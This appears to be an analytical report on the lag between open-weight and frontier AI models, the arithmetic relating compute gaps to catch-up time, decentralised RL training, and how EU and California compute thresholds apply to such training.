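Epoch AI has estimated how much extra pretraining it would have taken to match the gains from the first reasoning models. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Estimates for Claude ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a middle value of about 10-fold, and roughly half of the gain came from letting the model think longer when answering. This was a single large improvement, which other developers soon copied, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly rate.

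If everyone benefits equally from a better method, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find new methods faster. Those companies can't run as many experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

Copying published methods is easier and can be quick. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. But the larger labs can read published work too, and turning a copied method into a trained model still takes months.

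### How far behind are open models?

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so researchers often compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which it would have been close to the best model in the world.

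Epoch AI's definition of "close" is generous, since the open model needs only a 5% chance of being better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score seems the more natural way to measure catching up, and it raises the average lag to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months by the generous definition.

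The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months.

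Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, from September and October 2026. The table shows all of these alongside DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model.

| What was compared | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
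| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI gives two reasons its general estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, so an outside comparison leaves out the unreleased ones.

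A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Even so, a model half a year behind can be very useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, SemiAnalysis's Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

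### Why a large spending gap can mean a short lag

A steady lag of a few months may seem hard to square with a tenfold difference in compute. Simple arithmetic can explain it. Suppose that a frontier lab has k times as much compute as a follower, that both increase their compute f-fold a year, and that the compute needed to reach an old level falls g-fold a year. After t years, the follower has f^t times as much compute and needs g^t times less. It catches up with the lab's old level when these two gains together equal k, so the lag in years is

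t = ln(k) / ln(f × g)

The table assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 16-fold | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |

If the ratio between the two budgets stays constant, so does the lag, even as the difference in dollars grows. A follower with a hundredth of the frontier's compute is only twice as far behind as one with a tenth. The measured lags of four to seven months fit a tenfold gap only if catch-up is as fast as the higher estimates suggest, or if the tests make open models look better than they are. Both are probably true to some extent.

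Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is an example of a smaller developer keeping up with less compute. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 almost six months earlier with about 11 times as much compute. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 with about 86 times as much, although Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

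In 2026, models from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba determined how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier, and these companies have large clusters or large rental budgets. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 10 to 100 times as much compute as the largest training runs on pooled machines by the end of 2025. Those pooled runs used about a thousandth of the frontier's compute, so going by the table, they would be 15 to 31 months behind.

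A network of volunteers or a university group can do better than that by downloading Kimi or GLM and training it further. It would then be only a few months behind, but mostly because of what Moonshot or Z.ai had spent. Such models may also become scarcer. Alibaba already keeps its best ones closed, and Meta, once the best-known supporter of open models, has been moving away from them.

### What could change the lag

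Frontier labs could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Rivals then couldn't train their own models on the strongest models' outputs, and outside tests would understate the gap. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will match the recent jump in hacking skill seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Distillation could also work less well for the skills that matter next. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive hacking but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, possibly because a student model can't learn to write attacks from a teacher model that refuses to write them. Xiaomi's low ExploitBench score is consistent with this, but security made up only 4% of its RL tasks, which may have been too little training.

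AI tools could speed up the leading labs' own research. Discussing the evidence with Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex, its programming agent, was doubling every month. He takes this as a sign that they get a lot of value from it, but not as strong evidence that AI research is about to start accelerating on its own. Some of the growth may also come from researchers moving work to Codex that they used to do in ChatGPT.

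A moderate speed-up would still matter if only the leaders had it. If AI tools made a frontier lab's compute three times as productive, a tenfold compute gap would have the effect of a thirtyfold one, and by the formula above the lag would grow by about half. Followers can use AI tools too, but a frontier lab can use its newest model internally before anyone else can.

The compute gap could change. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less certain about later years.

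## Who gains from rollouts that can run anywhere, and what does it mean for rules based on compute?

The largest companies probably gain the most, because they can afford to use every extra site they find. Smaller companies can start training sooner on rented chips, and volunteers can help train small models, but small developers still can't afford a frontier-sized run. Rules based on training compute can therefore still cover the largest runs, but they are getting worse at covering every model above a given level of ability.

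| | Location | Waiting time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Several medium-sized sites can replace one huge one | Shorter, since smaller sites get power sooner | About the same, but lower if the chips would otherwise be idle |
| Companies that rent chips | Several providers can share the rollouts | Shorter when no single provider has enough free chips | The same, unless the scattered chips are cheaper |
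| Research groups and volunteers | No large cluster needed, but only for small models | Depends on how many people join | Shared among the contributors |

### Joining several sites

Frontier labs have trouble finding enough electricity in one place. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The article describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split between 23 sites in the eastern half of the country. Each site is near a gas power plant with at least 300 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre connects them. In 100 days, the run would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training used.

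Epoch AI chose pretraining for this test because it is the hardest case. Each site trains its own copy of a 72-trillion-parameter model on part of every batch, and the sites must combine their gradients before starting the next batch. A batch takes about 4.8 seconds, so the exchange has to finish in about 240 milliseconds to keep the delay below 5%. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes another 190 milliseconds.

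That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. In the worst case, the run would take five days longer than at a single site.

Rollouts need far less bandwidth than pretraining. If the trainer finished a step every 20 minutes, roughly as in INTELLECT-2, a site would need about 1 terabit per second to receive all 72 trillion weights in that time. That is one six-thousandth of the speed needed for pretraining. If the trainer sent only the 1% of weights that had changed, about 10 gigabits per second would be enough, which Epoch AI treats as the speed of a business internet connection.

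Labs already train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public. Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to a remark by Dylan Patel in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. None of these reports is specifically about RL.

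Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it. A single site has fewer points of failure and needs fewer kinds of permit. It would also suit any future training method that needs more communication.

### Using idle chips

A lab that serves customers has some chips that sit idle when demand is low. It could use them for rollouts at those times and stop when demand returns, though it would have to delay or repeat some work. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025. If we assume that a quarter of that half was idle on average, the spare chips would have equalled about 220,000 H100s by the end of the year. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's total capacity would have had fewer chips than that for all its work.

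This could lower a frontier lab's costs, because the lab has already paid for the chips and would need only some extra electricity. No lab seems to have published how much RL it does this way. The opportunity may be small now, since demand for tokens is growing faster than supply.

### Renting from several providers

A company with money and an open base model can rent the chips it lacks, as MiniMax did when it trained M1 on 512 rented H800s for three weeks. If no provider had had 512 free but four had each had 128, the run would have taken about twelve weeks at a single provider. It could still have taken about three weeks with the trainer at one provider and the rollouts spread over all four, as long as the trainer needed no more than a quarter of the chips. That share is realistic at INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training.

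At equal prices, MiniMax would have paid about $530,000 either way, so it would have saved nine weeks but no money. Nine weeks is valuable to a company only four to seven months behind the best closed models. The advantage is smaller with a trillion-parameter model, because the developer still has to find hundreds of well-connected chips in one place for the trainer.

### Research groups and volunteers

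Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which a community supplies the compute and nobody is in charge. When they wrote, no project had fully achieved decentralised training. INTELLECT-2 was between the two, because Prime Intellect ran the trainer.

For these groups, spreading the work across many locations removes the need to own or rent a large cluster. It lowers the organiser's costs only if contributors charge less than a data centre would. By mid-2025, the best-known start-ups in this field had raised a total of about $145 million, less than 0.3% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The start-ups hoped to train models as good as o3 by the end of 2025.

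The models so far have been modest. Kryś and colleagues cite a retest in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether decentralised training caused this or whether the retest exposed a wider problem with RL studies.

Specialised models are a more promising use. People and companies hold a lot of data they won't give to an AI developer, such as private conversations and records from cars. A network could train on this data without collecting it in one place, which might produce models that suit a local need better than a frontier model. Epoch AI also thinks decentralised projects could produce larger open models than exist today, though these would still be behind the frontier.

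Large companies can use the same methods. Google DeepMind and Meta already research decentralised training, partly because it can use older chips.

### How the EU counts rollouts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

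The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the FLOP. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The annex on training compute has a rule for synthetic data that seems to cover RL rollouts, though the annex does not mention them. A developer that trains on non-public generated data must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any data it discarded. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. On this reading, the compute for the groups of rollouts that INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded would count too.

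The table applies the guidelines to the parts of an RL bill. Where it has "probably", the text leaves some room for doubt.

| Work | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | Yes |
| Rollouts, including discarded ones | Probably, unless the developer publishes them |
| Running a grader model | Probably, since it contributes to the model's abilities |
| Training a grader model | No |
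| Training the teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The place where the work runs makes no difference. A developer may estimate its compute as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. A thousand scattered chips count exactly as much as a thousand in one building. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%.

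For models without systemic risk, a narrower definition includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A strict reading excludes generation. In *Divergent Paths*, generation took 89% of the FLOP, so the same RL run would count as about nine times as much compute under the broad definition as under the narrow one.

### Changing somebody else's model

A developer that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the threshold as exceptional.

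The figures for known RL runs support that. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit for an outside developer would be 1.1 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1's RL took roughly 5 × 10²², less than a twentieth of that limit. Kimi K2.5's training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its limit would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴. At the efficiency assumed for R1, an outside developer would have to spend about $11 million on RL to reach it.

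But the rule could matter more as RL grows. If an outside company gave a base model as much RL compute as pretraining compute, the proportion that xAI claimed for Grok 4, it would reach three times the limit. It would then have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company would also take on the heavier duties.

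The Commission seems to have kept small research groups in mind. It first proposed 10²² FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final texts. It raised the figure to 10²³ after deciding that the Act should not cover the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research.

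California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether a company has to meet the law's transparency requirements also depends on its revenue, according to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The largest pooled runs by the end of 2025 used less than 1/150 of the threshold amount of compute.

### Why the largest runs should stay visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee AI through compute, told Transformer that governments are less likely than some researchers fear to lose track of frontier training once it no longer needs enormous data centres. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

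Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion. It doubts that decentralised projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, so the most powerful models should keep coming from companies that governments can easily find. This argument assumes that frontier budgets will stay far above what anyone else can raise. A pooled network with as much investment as Bitcoin could have done a frontier-sized training run at the end of 2025. But the largest actual pooled runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, which keep growing.

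Transformer's article lists large buildings and new fibre cables among the signs governments could watch for, but warns that RL may need neither. The bandwidth calculation above supports that warning. Chip purchases and rental bills are more dependable evidence, because a developer has to pay for the same compute wherever it runs.

### Why the rules could weaken anyway

Kryś and colleagues agree that the richest companies will probably keep their lead and that export controls on chips will still matter. But they think compute-based rules could weaken. A developer could split a training run among cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Providers could detect this more easily by sharing information, but work on such checks is progressing too slowly. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the EU, also discusses the difficulty of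 verifying training runs that nobody has declared.

Their other concern is that nobody would be able to switch off a fully decentralised network. RL with scattered rollouts is only partly decentralised, because whoever controls the trainer can stop the run. But the trainer may be small. If Microsoft AI's 768 trainer chips each used about as much power as the previous chip model, together they would draw less than 2 megawatts, far less than the gigawatt campuses that governments can easily see.

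Ord's argument depends on inference scaling, not on machines being spread across many sites. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, an answer with the extra inference would cost $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but someone with a handful of important tasks might. The example is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since Ord notes that the gains often level off well before this point.

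He also worries about models that companies use only internally. Rollouts count towards the EU threshold, but he writes that oversight starts only when a company puts the model on the EU market. The Commission's definition is somewhat broader, because internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that used a model purely for its own research might still escape oversight.

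These arguments assume much less about small developers' budgets. They hold even if small developers can't match frontier labs' compute, as long as the compute needed for a worrying ability keeps falling or the user can pay for more inference. If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take 10²⁴ in about two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP would then miss new models that have the ability.

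This already seems to be happening. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, yet Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below the EU compute threshold and Grok 4 is about 50 times above it. Better methods and distillation may explain this gap, but scattered rollouts don't. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training yield different amounts of capability for the same compute, so a single total can mislead even when a developer reports it honestly.

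The same threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would cover fewer of these models but miss even more of the efficient models like Kimi K2.5.

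The two readings mostly apply to different questions. A government can still find out who is training the most powerful models by tracking spending and chips, but to find every model with a certain dangerous skill, it has to test what models can do when given plenty of inference compute. The EU can act on such tests because the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. Ord writes that California could not switch to capability thresholds under SB 53 as it stands.
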